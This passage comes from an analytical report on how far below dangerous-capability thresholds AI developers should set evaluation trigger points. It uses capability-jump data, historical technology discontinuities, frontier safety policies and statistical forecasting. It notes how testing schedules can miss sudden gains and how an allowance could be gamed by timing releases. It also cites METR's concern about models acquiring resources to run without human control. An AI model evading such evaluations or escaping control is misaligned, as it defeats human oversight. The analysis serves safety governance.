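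Epoch AI's estimate deserves more weight because it is later and covers the right version of the model. Its 90% interval is wide but entirely above zero. A model that begins a six-month period on trend and ends it seven months ahead has made about 13 months of progress, so the allowance would have had to be 2.2 times average growth. At the ends of the 90% interval, the multiple is 1.5 and 3.2. For GPT-5.5, it would have been about 1.5.

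The jump was uneven across neighbouring skills. Epoch AI found clear evidence of a large advance in writing exploits but not in finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic was then offering up to $100 million in credits for such work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A developer who measured "cyber ability" as one quantity could have missed the important advance in writing exploits or exaggerated the changes in other skills.

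#### Sudden success on a single task

The sharpest rises have been on individual tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into exploits that could read a secret file. Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8% of trials, and Opus 5, two months later, did so in 52.4%, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained it on cybersecurity. The share of trials with at least partial progress rose less, from 68.8% to 87.2%, so a developer who tracked partial progress would have had more warning.

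AISI's simulated corporate network shows the same thing. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, but Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt, as *How good is Mythos?* notes. A small increase in the average number of steps completed can take a model from no completed attacks to several.

Researchers argued about this pattern a few years earlier under the name "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described abilities that were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row and gives no credit for nine, raising the success rate per step from 50%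 to 80% to 95% raises the score from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Much of the suddenness disappeared when the score gave partial credit. This is a good reason to measure gains on a smooth scale, as the logistic curves behind the ECI do. The jumps can still be harmful, though, because some dangers are also all-or-nothing. An exploit can do a great deal of damage if every step works and none if the last step fails.

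### What can cause a jump

New training methods are the best-documented cause of large jumps. The largest gain in the public record coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic attributes its own jump to research advances. The developer usually learns about a new method from trial runs on small models, before outsiders see it in a released model. It could bring forward its next full assessment when it decides to use the method on a large model.

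An unusually large increase in compute can also produce a jump, even if methods don't change. Suppose that a fourfold increase in effective compute normally adds about 6 points, and that a developer makes one such increase every six months. If its next model instead uses sixteen times the effective compute of the last one, it should expect a gain of about 12 points. That is twice the usual gain per half-year, but exactly on trend when plotted against compute. An allowance based on past gains per half-year doesn't account for the larger increase in compute. The developer chose the size of the model, though, so it can anticipate the jump and either enlarge the allowance or run a full test partway through training.

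A model can become more capable after its developer has trained and tested it if it gets a better scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. When Anthropic tested how much Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of low-level code, the model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Its successor, Mythos Preview, achieved a 399-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold one with 40 hours, so the scaffold alone took Opus 4.6 from below the 8-hour mark to above the 40-hour mark. The exact sizes mean little, because these are best results on a single task, on which Opus 4.5 had beaten Opus 4.6 under standard conditions. But the assessment interval gives no protection against such a gain, because no new model prompts a test.

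More computing power at the time of use has a similar effect. AISI found that larger token budgets help newer models most, so a fall in prices could give users access to abilities that a test run on a small budget missed. *How good is Mythos?* notes that GPT-5.5 cost four to five times less per token than Mythos Preview, so equal results at an equal number of tokens give an attacker with a fixed budget access to much more ability.

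A person's capabilities can jump overnight if they gain access to a restricted model or its weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same trained model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that pass cyber requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, it therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Someone who obtained the version without those safeguards, or stole the weights, would go from Opus 4.8's 8.8% success rate on the Firefox exploits to Mythos 5's 88.4% without any further training. A developer therefore needs to measure gains on the unrestricted model. If it measured the public one, it would record almost no growth until the safeguards failed.

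Measurement errors can also create or hide jumps. *How good is Mythos?* found Mythos Preview ten months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which the model scored 93.9%. OpenAI had already shown that at least 16% of the problems were faulty, and the analysis concluded that memorised answers were a likely explanation. Hardware differences hid part of a jump in Anthropic's own test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. The original runs used whichever processor was free, and Mythos Preview's average speed-up was 42, compared with 30 for Opus 4.6. On fixed hardware the averages were 61 and 31, so the original runs had hidden more than half of the gain.

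### Jumps in the history of technology

Three years of AI data cannot show how often jumps occur over the long run, so some researchers have looked at other technologies. The most thorough study comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, which published its main results in 2020. The researchers collected long-run measures such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. For each new record, they extrapolated the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of it the record was. They called a record more than ten years ahead a discontinuity, and one more than a hundred years ahead a large discontinuity.

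The researchers found ten events that caused a large discontinuity and were documented well enough to trust, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. About a third of the 38 trends they studied contained at least one. The average rate across all the trends was roughly one per thousand years of data, and about 1.4% of new records were large discontinuities. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump.

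In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on this study and set out the assumptions behind the company's safety work. One of them, "approximate continuity", is that general AI capability will not jump far when inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They judged large discontinuities rare enough for a developer to proceed by testing each generation of models and adjusting. Because the assumption concerns growth relative to inputs, capability could still grow very fast in calendar time if the inputs themselves speed up.

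The rarity of large discontinuities in the AI Impacts study is reasonable evidence against a jump from harmless to catastrophic in one step. It is much less relevant to the size of an allowance, because the study counts only much larger jumps. At 13.6 points a year, a model would have to be 136 points above Anthropic's line, or ten years of growth, to count as even a small discontinuity. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. A developer's allowance could be too small in every second interval without any jump large enough for AI Impacts to record, so large discontinuities can be rare even if gains often far exceed the average.

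The historical work indicates how large the rare cases can be. AI Impacts put the nuclear weapon thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in explosives, far beyond its hundred-year mark. One would expect a fat tail to produce a few cases of that size among many ordinary records. But AI Impacts combined very different technologies, and a collection of trends can have a fat tail even if most of the individual trends do not.

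### Does the AI record show a fat tail?

The simplest test for a fat tail is to check how unusual the largest gain is. The frontier's six half-year gains have a mean of 6.05 points and a standard deviation of 4.3, so the largest, 12.67 points in late 2024, is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The largest of six draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so these six gains don't require a fat tail.

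Gains between record-setting models cannot be negative and are often close to zero, so a normal distribution suits them badly. The exponential distribution is a better comparison. It is also a common dividing line, in that statisticians often call a tail heavy if it falls off more slowly than an exponential one. In a sample of n gains from an exponential distribution, the largest is on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

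times the sample mean. The next table sets this figure beside the ratios calculated earlier from Epoch AI's scores.

| Record | Number of gains | Largest divided by mean | Average for an exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, by half-year | 6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Frontier, by record-setting model | 17 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI, by half-year | 6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI, by model | 13 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
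| Anthropic, by half-year from January 2024 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, by model | 13 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

All six ratios are below the exponential average. The records overlap heavily, so they are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to six. Still, the largest gains so far are no larger than a distribution without a fat tail would produce.

The observed jumps do not show that the tail is thin, because small samples from a fat-tailed distribution usually miss the rare values that make the tail fat. For example, a power law in which each doubling in size divides the frequency by four has infinite variance, yet in a typical sample of six, the largest value is only about 1.7 times the mean. The observed ratio of 2.1 is therefore unremarkable whether the distribution has a very fat tail or no fat tail at all.

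The largest of n values can never be more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations above their mean, which is 2.04 for six values. If the largest frontier gain had been 100 points instead of 12.67, it would still have been about two standard deviations above the mean, because it would also have raised the standard deviation.

No half-year since July 2023 has brought a gain of 15 points, but this is also weak evidence against gains of that size. If they had a 39% chance of occurring in any half-year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in six half-years. At a more realistic rate of one in twenty, that chance would be about 74%. Counting individual models instead of half-years would not help, because most of the large gains would then come from the same few months and the same change of method.

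#### A mixture of ordinary gains and rare jumps

The mechanisms described above suggest instead that gains come from a mixture of two processes. In most intervals, a developer improves its models by familiar means, and the gains cluster around an average. Occasionally, a new method or an unusually large model adds a jump to the usual gain. This mixture can produce the same record as a fat-tailed distribution.

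In an example with invented numbers close to the sizes seen so far, ordinary half-year gains are normally distributed with a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 2, and in one half-year out of ten a jump adds another 6. A gain of at least 12.67 points, the largest on record, then has a probability of about 3.7% per half-year. The power law from before can be scaled to give that gain the same probability. A gain of 20 points or more would then occur in about one half-year out of 67 under the power law, but in about one out of 300,000 under the mixture of ordinary gains and jumps.

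Existing data cannot show whether the tail is fat or thin, because the two differ only in gains larger than any yet seen. Extreme-value models estimate the probability of such gains by assuming a shape for the tail, so their results depend more on that assumption than on the observed gains.

The Mythos case fits the mixture well. The models before it followed a line closely, one model landed 5.8 points above the line, and its successor advanced at about the old rate. The case fits less well with a single distribution from which every gain is an independent draw, since Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed on the line while Mythos Preview was already far above it. That suggests a specific cause that affected some models and not others. But one clear case is weak evidence of how often jumps come, and it sets no upper limit on their size. The invented mixture's results depend mostly on the figure of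 6 points. If jumps vary widely in size, or if two causes coincide in one interval, the mixture has a fat tail too.

Whether the tail is fat also depends on the scale. Even if gains in ECI points were normally distributed, gains in hours of time horizon would have a fat tail, because each added point multiplies the horizon. At the early rate of about 5 points per doubling, the mean half-year gain multiplies the time horizon by about 2.3 and the largest by about 5.8. A developer can avoid this artificial tail by measuring in ECI points or doublings, but success on individual dangerous tasks, such as the Firefox exploits, still rises steeply with capability.

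The data on general capability do not show a fat tail, but there are far too few data points to rule one out. Gains of about twice the average occurred at the frontier in 2024 and at Anthropic in 2026, and an allowance equal to average growth would have been too small both times. The evidence for large departures from average growth is stronger for cyber ability, where plausible estimates for Mythos Preview range from one and a half to three times the average. Developers have published no comparable series for biology.

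## Setting the allowance at average growth

The simplest way to size an allowance is to set it to the growth expected over one assessment interval. The developer estimates average growth per year, multiplies it by the length of the interval in years, and subtracts the result from the capability threshold to get the trigger point.

Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer that tests every six months would set an allowance of 7 points. If its threshold were 170, the trigger point would be 163, just above Claude Fable 5's score of 162.48. Average growth would bring that model's successor to about 169.5 by the next assessment, just below the threshold.

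### Estimating the average

A developer can estimate average growth by dividing the total rise by the total time, or by fitting a straight line through every model that set a new record. From o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the highest score rose by 25.84 points in 635 days, or 14.9 points a year. Epoch AI fitted a line through all thirteen record-setting models of that period and got 14.2 points a year. The fitted line is better because simple division uses only two scores. If o1-mini's score were 2 points too high, simple division would be wrong by about 1.2 points a year and the fitted line by about 0.6.

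On a scale where growth multiplies, the developer takes a root of the annual growth factor instead of a fraction of it. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, it grows by the square root of 35, or about 5.9-fold, in six months. The developer then divides the threshold by 5.9 to get the trigger point.

Capability keeps growing during testing, so the interval should run from one test to the date when the next test's result can take effect. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a full assessment becoming due. Adding that month lengthens a six-month interval to seven months and raises the allowance from 7 points to 8.2.

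### What policies have prescribed

Anthropic's original sixfold buffer was the fourfold testing interval plus some slack, not an estimate of average growth. Anthropic could stop and test whenever effective compute had risen fourfold, so it controlled how much effective compute grew between tests, though not how much dangerous ability grew. Outsiders found it hard to see how the buffer related to test results. One reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* had to guess that the company's "yellow line" tests were meant to sit sixfold below its "red line".

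Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 but kept the fourfold interval. It also let improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, accumulate for six months instead of three before a new full assessment. Staff would informally forecast how much test results might improve before the next round, instead of using a fixed buffer. Anthropic explained that specific methods went out of date quickly, and that the science of evaluation could not yet support "confident predictions about the precise buffer".

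The resulting policy required Anthropic to make the case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. It also let the company adjust the interval. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic also wanted to leave room for improvements outsiders might make to a stolen or customised model, but called such effects very difficult to estimate.

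Multiplying a yearly growth rate by the interval between assessments only works if the developer keeps to that interval. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, and asked it to commit to a full assessment at least every six months. A commenter writing on Anthropic's behalf replied that the policy already contained that commitment.

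#### The 35-fold estimate

The same policy did contain an estimate of average growth, which Anthropic used for another purpose. It covers roughly 2018 to May 2024 and multiplies three yearly rates:

- The compute used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold.
- Better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold increase.
- Improvements after training were worth a further threefold increase, according to an informal estimate by Anthropic.

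Together these give about 35-fold growth a year. Anthropic used this figure to define a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A model would reach the threshold if effective compute grew, or seemed likely to grow, as much in one year as it does in two average years. That is 35 times 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

The estimate would give a six-month allowance of 5.9-fold, almost exactly the buffer that Anthropic had abandoned. The match may well be a coincidence, and it depends on the informal third figure. The allowance would be 4.8-fold if improvements after training were worth twofold a year, and 7.7-fold if they were worth fivefold.

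The fourfold testing interval excluded those later improvements, so the relevant average growth rate is 4.2 times 2.8, or about 12-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months. Under average growth, the compute limit and the six-month limit would have been reached at about the same time.

#### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system with Risk Reports, published every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that these go further than system cards by assessing the overall level of risk. Anthropic's July 2026 policy also requires a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before. A similar rule covers models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. The policy has no compute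 interval or numerical margin. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned AI the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale.

Under the July policy, Anthropic also no longer relies on a long-run average alone as the baseline for the research threshold. To reach the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. A higher baseline makes this threshold harder to reach, whereas using the same high rate in an allowance would trigger safeguards earlier, so a rate that is cautious for one purpose may not be cautious for the other.

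#### Other developers and the EU

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework places its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its critical levels but gives no statistical basis for the gap. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally called for testing whenever effective compute more than doubled. Its April 2025 version covers any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, and sets no numerical allowance for growth.

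The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to include a "safety margin" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability gains after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, and the chance that safeguards fail. The chapter gives no formula, but a company would struggle to justify a margin equal to average growth, because the margin must reflect uncertainty as well as expected change.

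| Policy | When the developer tests or reports | Margin for growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months of later improvements | Sixfold effective compute | The testing interval plus slack |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | After a fourfold rise or six months of later improvements | No number | Informal forecasts for each model |
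| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | No number | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | More often if progress makes the buffer inadequate | "Marginally earlier" than the critical level | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before releases that might reach a threshold | No number | None stated |
| EU code | At points in development that the company defines | A margin appropriate to the risk | No formula, but it must reflect uncertainty |

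None of these rules sets the margin at an average of measured gains or at a stated percentile. An average-growth rule would at least be more explicit than current policies, because outsiders could check the arithmetic.

### The case for the average

A developer needs far less data to estimate an average than a percentile. If any one of the thirteen models in Epoch AI's data is dropped and the line refitted, the yearly rate stays between 13.8 and 14.6 points, which keeps the six-month allowance between 6.9 and 7.3. By comparison, if o1 had been released 16 days later, the largest half-year gain would have changed by almost two points.

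The average is also hard to manipulate. A developer that wanted a smaller allowance could delay a release to split a large gain between two intervals, or count minor updates as new models. Neither changes the average yearly rise much if the record is long enough. The starting date is easier to abuse. The highest score has risen by 11.2 points a year since GPT-4 in March 2023, which gives an allowance of 5.6 instead of 7. A developer should therefore choose the period before it sees the result, and publish its reasons.

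An allowance set at average growth is nearly as safe as a larger one where gains vary little, and it can also be adequate where an underestimate is easy to correct. The Anthropic policy of 2025 listed stopgap measures for a model that turned out to need stronger safeguards immediately, such as blocking some responses, switching users to a weaker model in one field or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If staff can put these in place within days, an underestimate causes a short period of exposure. That may be tolerable for a danger that builds up slowly through ordinary use of a product, but it is much less so for the theft of a model's weights, which the developer cannot reverse. A developer could reasonably use average growth for some deployment safeguards and a larger allowance for security.

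### Gains scatter around a correct average

Even if the estimate of 14 points a year is exactly right, a particular half-year can bring much more than 7 points. If half-year gains are distributed symmetrically around their average, about half will exceed it. If they follow an exponential distribution, with many small gains and a few large ones, about 37% will.

For example, the best public model on 23 October 2025 was GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.29. Exactly six months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.71. The gain of 11.4 points exceeded the allowance by 4.4, although Epoch AI's fitted line did not get steeper. The excess came from the frontier moving from 2.8 points below the line to 1.6 points above it.

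By 1 September 2026, no public model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score, and the frontier had fallen about 2.7 points below the trend line. If the trend holds, the expected gain over the following six months is about 9.8 points, because the frontier has to catch up as well as grow. A developer can improve the basic procedure to allow for this by measuring the distance from its current score to the line's predicted position at the next assessment. This correction would be too large if growth had slowed, but that error would lead to an early trigger rather than a miss.

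A miss rate of 40% or 50% sounds alarming, but it overstates how often models would cross the threshold without safeguards. Most models are not just below the trigger point when the interval begins. Suppose that gains are independent of one another and the threshold falls at an arbitrary place in the sequence of scores. The chance that a model jumps from below the trigger point to above the threshold in one interval is then

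average excess of the gain over the allowance / average gain,

where the excess counts as zero whenever the allowance is large enough.

In the previous section's invented example, ordinary half-year gains have a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 2, and one half-year in ten adds a 6-point jump, so the mean gain is 6.6. An allowance of 6.6 is too small in about 44% of half-years, but the excess averages only about 1 point across all half-years, so the chance of crossing a given threshold without safeguards is about 15%. For a developer whose models will pass four widely spaced thresholds, the chance of crossing at least one without safeguards is about 49%. Whether 15% is acceptable depends on the harm, but for mass-casualty weapons it seems far too high.

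Testing more often makes the shortfalls smaller, but it doesn't make the average a more reliable guide to each gain. If growth consists of many small independent steps, cutting the interval to a quarter cuts the mean gain to a quarter but the standard deviation only to a half. A six-month gain of 7 points, give or take 2, becomes a six-week gain of 1.75, give or take 1, so the typical error rises from 29% of the allowance to 57%. Shorter intervals don't shrink a sudden jump, so the 5.8 points by which Claude Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's trend would be larger relative to a six-week allowance than to a six-month one.

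### The average itself can change

An accurate average of past growth can also be a poor forecast. Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier improved by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A developer that knew the earlier rate exactly would have set a six-month allowance of 3 points, when the later rate implied 7.

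Judging by Epoch AI's two fitted lines, the 3-point allowance would have been 8.7 points too small in the six months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. On that date the older line stood at 132.6 and the newer one at 137.3. Six months later the newer line had reached 144.3. A developer that moved from the old line to the new one would have gained 11.7 points, with 4.7 from the step between the lines and 7 from a half-year at the new rate. In every later half-year the allowance would have been about 4 points too small on average, even with no further steps, until the developer revised it.

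#### When the change happened

A separate analysis by Epoch AI put the acceleration earlier, on 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. It found that growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of about 1.9, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

The difference in dates probably comes largely from the method. The April estimate used two line segments that had to meet, so the fit could not include a sudden step. To reach the higher scores of reasoning models, the second segment had to start rising before those models came out. The estimate of 6 and 14 points used two separate lines, which allowed a step. The April analysis also included some models from before 2023 and stopped in December 2025, while the later one covered 2023 to September 2026.

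For an allowance, how long the change took to establish matters more than its exact date. The April analysis had 20 months of data from after its estimated break. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models. A trend with a break scored better than a single straight line in about 90% of the resamples on one standard criterion, and in about 80% on another that penalises extra complexity more heavily. A cautious analyst could still have had doubts more than a year after growth sped up. A developer that waited for firm proof before raising its allowance would have used too small a figure throughout that time.

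Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* leaves open whether growth is still speeding up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the record and checked how well each predicted scores over the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, but several curves with continuous acceleration also performed well. If growth is continuously accelerating, any average of past growth is too low by the time the developer uses it. For example, if the yearly rate rose steadily from 12 points to 16 over the period measured, the average would be 14. A six-month allowance based on that average would be 7 points, but six months of growth at the rate reached by the end of the period would be 8.

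#### How quickly to revise

A developer that updates its average after every assessment will adapt to a change in growth, but how quickly depends on how much old data it keeps in the average. Suppose gains were 3 points per half-year for two years and then rose to 7, with no random variation.

| Half-years at the new rate | Average of all gains so far | Average of the last two gains |
|---|---|---|
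| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

After two years at the new rate, an allowance based on all the data is still 2 points too small. The average of the last two gains reaches the new rate within a year but is less precise. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of two gains has a standard error of 1.4, compared with 0.7 for the average of eight.

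One compromise is to calculate both the short and long averages and use the higher one. The allowance then rises soon after growth speeds up and falls only when the long average is also lower. It will tend to exceed average growth, because chance variation sometimes pushes the short average above the long one, but erring high is reasonable near a dangerous threshold.

The rate for general capability may also be wrong for a particular danger. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Those fields suit reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct results, because computers can check the answers automatically. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. A rate of 14 points a year could therefore be too high for biology now, but it could become too low if developers find a way to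 train models on biological tasks as effectively as they now do on code.

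## Setting the allowance at an upper percentile of a forecast

A forecast range shows how far the next gain could exceed the average and how likely that is. To set the allowance, a developer picks a probability, such as 95%, and finds the gain at that percentile of the forecast. For the frontier's six half-year gains, the forecast's 95th percentile is about 15.3 points, or two and a half times their mean. The right probability depends on how harmful a miss is compared with an early trigger. Most of the examples below use 95%.

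### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a forecast range for the cost of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. They treated progress as a random walk with drift. In each period the technology moves by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the level of the technology, μ is the drift and n is the shock. The shocks are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation K. Farmer and Lafond used the logarithm of cost for y, so a constant drift means that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. ECI points are meant to be equal steps, so the score can serve as y without taking a logarithm.

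A random walk and a trend line give different forecasts after an unusual gain. If progress follows a trend line, a model far above the line is a temporary deviation, and slower growth should follow. If progress is a random walk, the unusual gain is permanent and the expected size of the next gain doesn't change. The earlier correction added 2.7 points to the expected gain because the frontier was below Epoch AI's fitted line. That correction is right only if progress follows the line.

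Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. Anthropic's models have also behaved more like a random walk so far. Claude Mythos Preview was above the old trend, and its successor improved from that higher level at about the old rate.

### Deriving the range

Suppose a developer has m past gains with a mean of g and a standard deviation of s. It forecasts that the score will rise by τ × g over the next τ periods. The error in that forecast has two parts:

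error = τ(μ − g) + the sum of the next τ shocks.

The first part arises because g is only an estimate of the true drift. The mean of m independent gains has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, so this part contributes τ²K²/m. The second part comes from future shocks. Each has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute τK². The total variance is

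K²(τ + τ²/m).

For a single period this is K²(1 + 1/m). The developer does not know K and has to use s in its place. Dividing a normally distributed error by an estimated standard deviation produces a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. It has wider tails than the normal distribution, because a short record may have varied less than usual by luck. The 95th percentile of the next gain is therefore

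g + t × s × √(1 + 1/m),

where t is the value that a Student variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom stays below 95% of the time. This is the one-sided value, since only an unexpectedly large gain causes a miss. The t value in a standard 95% interval is two-sided and would give the 97.5th percentile instead.

Here g is the expected growth and s measures how much gains usually vary. The factor t scales s to the chosen probability and is larger when s is poorly estimated. The square root allows for the error in g. With a very long record, t would fall to 1.645 and the square root to 1.

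For τ periods, the percentile becomes

τg + t × s × √(τ + τ²/m).

### The range for the frontier's half-year gains

The six gains are 0, 3.81, 12.67, 4.84, 7.56 and 7.41 points, with a mean of 6.05. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 91.04. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 4.27. With five degrees of freedom, t is 2.015, and the square root of 1 + 1/6 is 1.080. The 95th percentile is

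6.05 + 2.015 × 4.27 × 1.080 = 15.3 points.

About 9.3 of those points are on top of the mean. The developer would need only 7.0 of them if it knew the true mean and standard deviation. Uncertainty about the mean adds 0.6, and uncertainty about the standard deviation adds 1.7.

With a threshold of 170, this allowance puts the trigger point at 154.7, a score GPT-5.2 Pro passed in December 2025. The allowance based on average growth put the trigger point at 163. If scores rise 14 points a year, the larger allowance triggers safeguards about seven months earlier.

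The result depends on which gains the developer counts:

| Gains used | Number | Mean | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 6.05 | 4.27 | 15.3 |
| Since July 2024 | 4 | 8.12 | 3.28 | 16.8 |
| All except the second half of 2024 | 5 | 4.72 | 3.10 | 12.0 |

Dropping the two slow half-years before reasoning models raises the mean by a third but the percentile by only about a tenth, because the remaining gains vary less, which partly offsets the higher mean. If a developer is unsure whether the old data still apply, the decision to include them therefore changes the allowance less when it is set at a percentile than when it is set at the average.

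Dropping the largest gain has a bigger effect. A developer might argue that the arrival of reasoning models was a one-off and leave out the second half of 2024. Its allowance would then be 12.0 points, less than the 12.67 the frontier gained in that half-year.

#### Other intervals

If a developer needs an extra month after each six-month interval to test and decide, τ is 7/6 and the allowance rises to 17.2 points. For a full year it is 26.1 points, less than twice the half-year figure, because a large shock in one half-year will often come with a smaller one in the other. For the same reason, the three-month allowance is 9.4 points, more than half the six-month one. The three-month figure also depends on shocks arriving in many small pieces, so it is too low if one new model can bring the whole jump.

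#### The assumption of normal shocks

The highest score among released models cannot fall unless Epoch AI revises its estimates, but the same calculation gives a 5% chance that the score will fall by more than 3.2 points.

An exponential distribution rules out negative gains. For m gains with mean g, its 95th percentile is m × g × (20^(1/m) − 1), after allowing for uncertainty about the mean. For the six frontier gains, this gives an allowance of 23.5 points, 8 more than the normal distribution gives. That allowance is probably too high, because an exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, and these gains varied less than that. But six gains are too few to choose between the two distributions, and the choice changes the allowance by more than the average half-year's growth.

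### How the method performed on other technologies

Six gains are too few to check a 95% forecast, because a perfect method would be expected to miss only 0.3 of them. Farmer and Lafond got around the same problem by pooling many technologies. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. At every date in each record, they forecast later costs using only the previous five yearly changes. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

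Errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was roughly twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to correlation between shocks. A good year tended to be followed by another, so progress ended up further from the forecast. When they added this correlation to the model, the errors matched a Student distribution well, and they found little evidence of fat tails.

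If forecasts of the ECI were wrong by the same factor, the margin above the mean would have to grow by a factor of the square root of two, from 9.3 points to 13.1, raising the allowance to about 19. The six frontier gains show no sign of the pattern, with a correlation of about −0.1 between one gain and the next, but Farmer and Lafond considered records of that length too short to estimate such a correlation.

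Most of their technologies were chemicals and other manufactured goods, so the results may not carry over to AI. It is encouraging, though, that AI progress has been no more erratic, relative to its speed, than progress in computer hardware. The yearly standard deviation was about 0.5 times the average yearly improvement for transistors and hard disks, 0.8 times for computer memory and 1.0 times for DNA sequencing. The AI frontier's ratio, converted to a yearly figure, is about 0.5.

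Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, roughly in proportion. So if growth speeds up and a developer raises g but keeps the s it calculated from a slower period, it will probably set the allowance too low.

Forecasting from inputs such as compute, instead of from time, may not narrow the range. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production for other technologies. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

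### METR's projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, after evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an upper percentile of a forecast to judge whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous over the following six months. It was concerned that AI systems might cause a disaster by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, or by acquiring and defending the resources to run without human control.

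METR added possible growth to the current model's capability level and checked whether the total would still be safe. Subtracting the same growth from the threshold, as an allowance does, would have led to the same decision.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then took three steps:

1. It created many artificial data sets by resampling its test results at random, a technique called bootstrapping. From each one it calculated a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
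2. It extended each of those horizons into the future at the matching growth rate. It started the clock 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of all the projections.

By April 2026 the projection reached 13 hours 25 minutes. METR acknowledged many ways to do the calculation but believed most would give less than 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either danger. Confidential information from OpenAI supported the 20-hour figure, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

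The projected horizon was about five times the measured one, or 2.3 doublings longer. METR's earlier work had found doubling times of seven months over the long run and four months more recently. At those rates, five months of average growth would have taken the model to between 4.4 and 6.4 hours, so METR's projection was two to three times what average growth would have given. A small part of that difference comes from starting the growth period 60 days early, which raised the projection by 20% to 40%.

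#### Which uncertainties the percentile included

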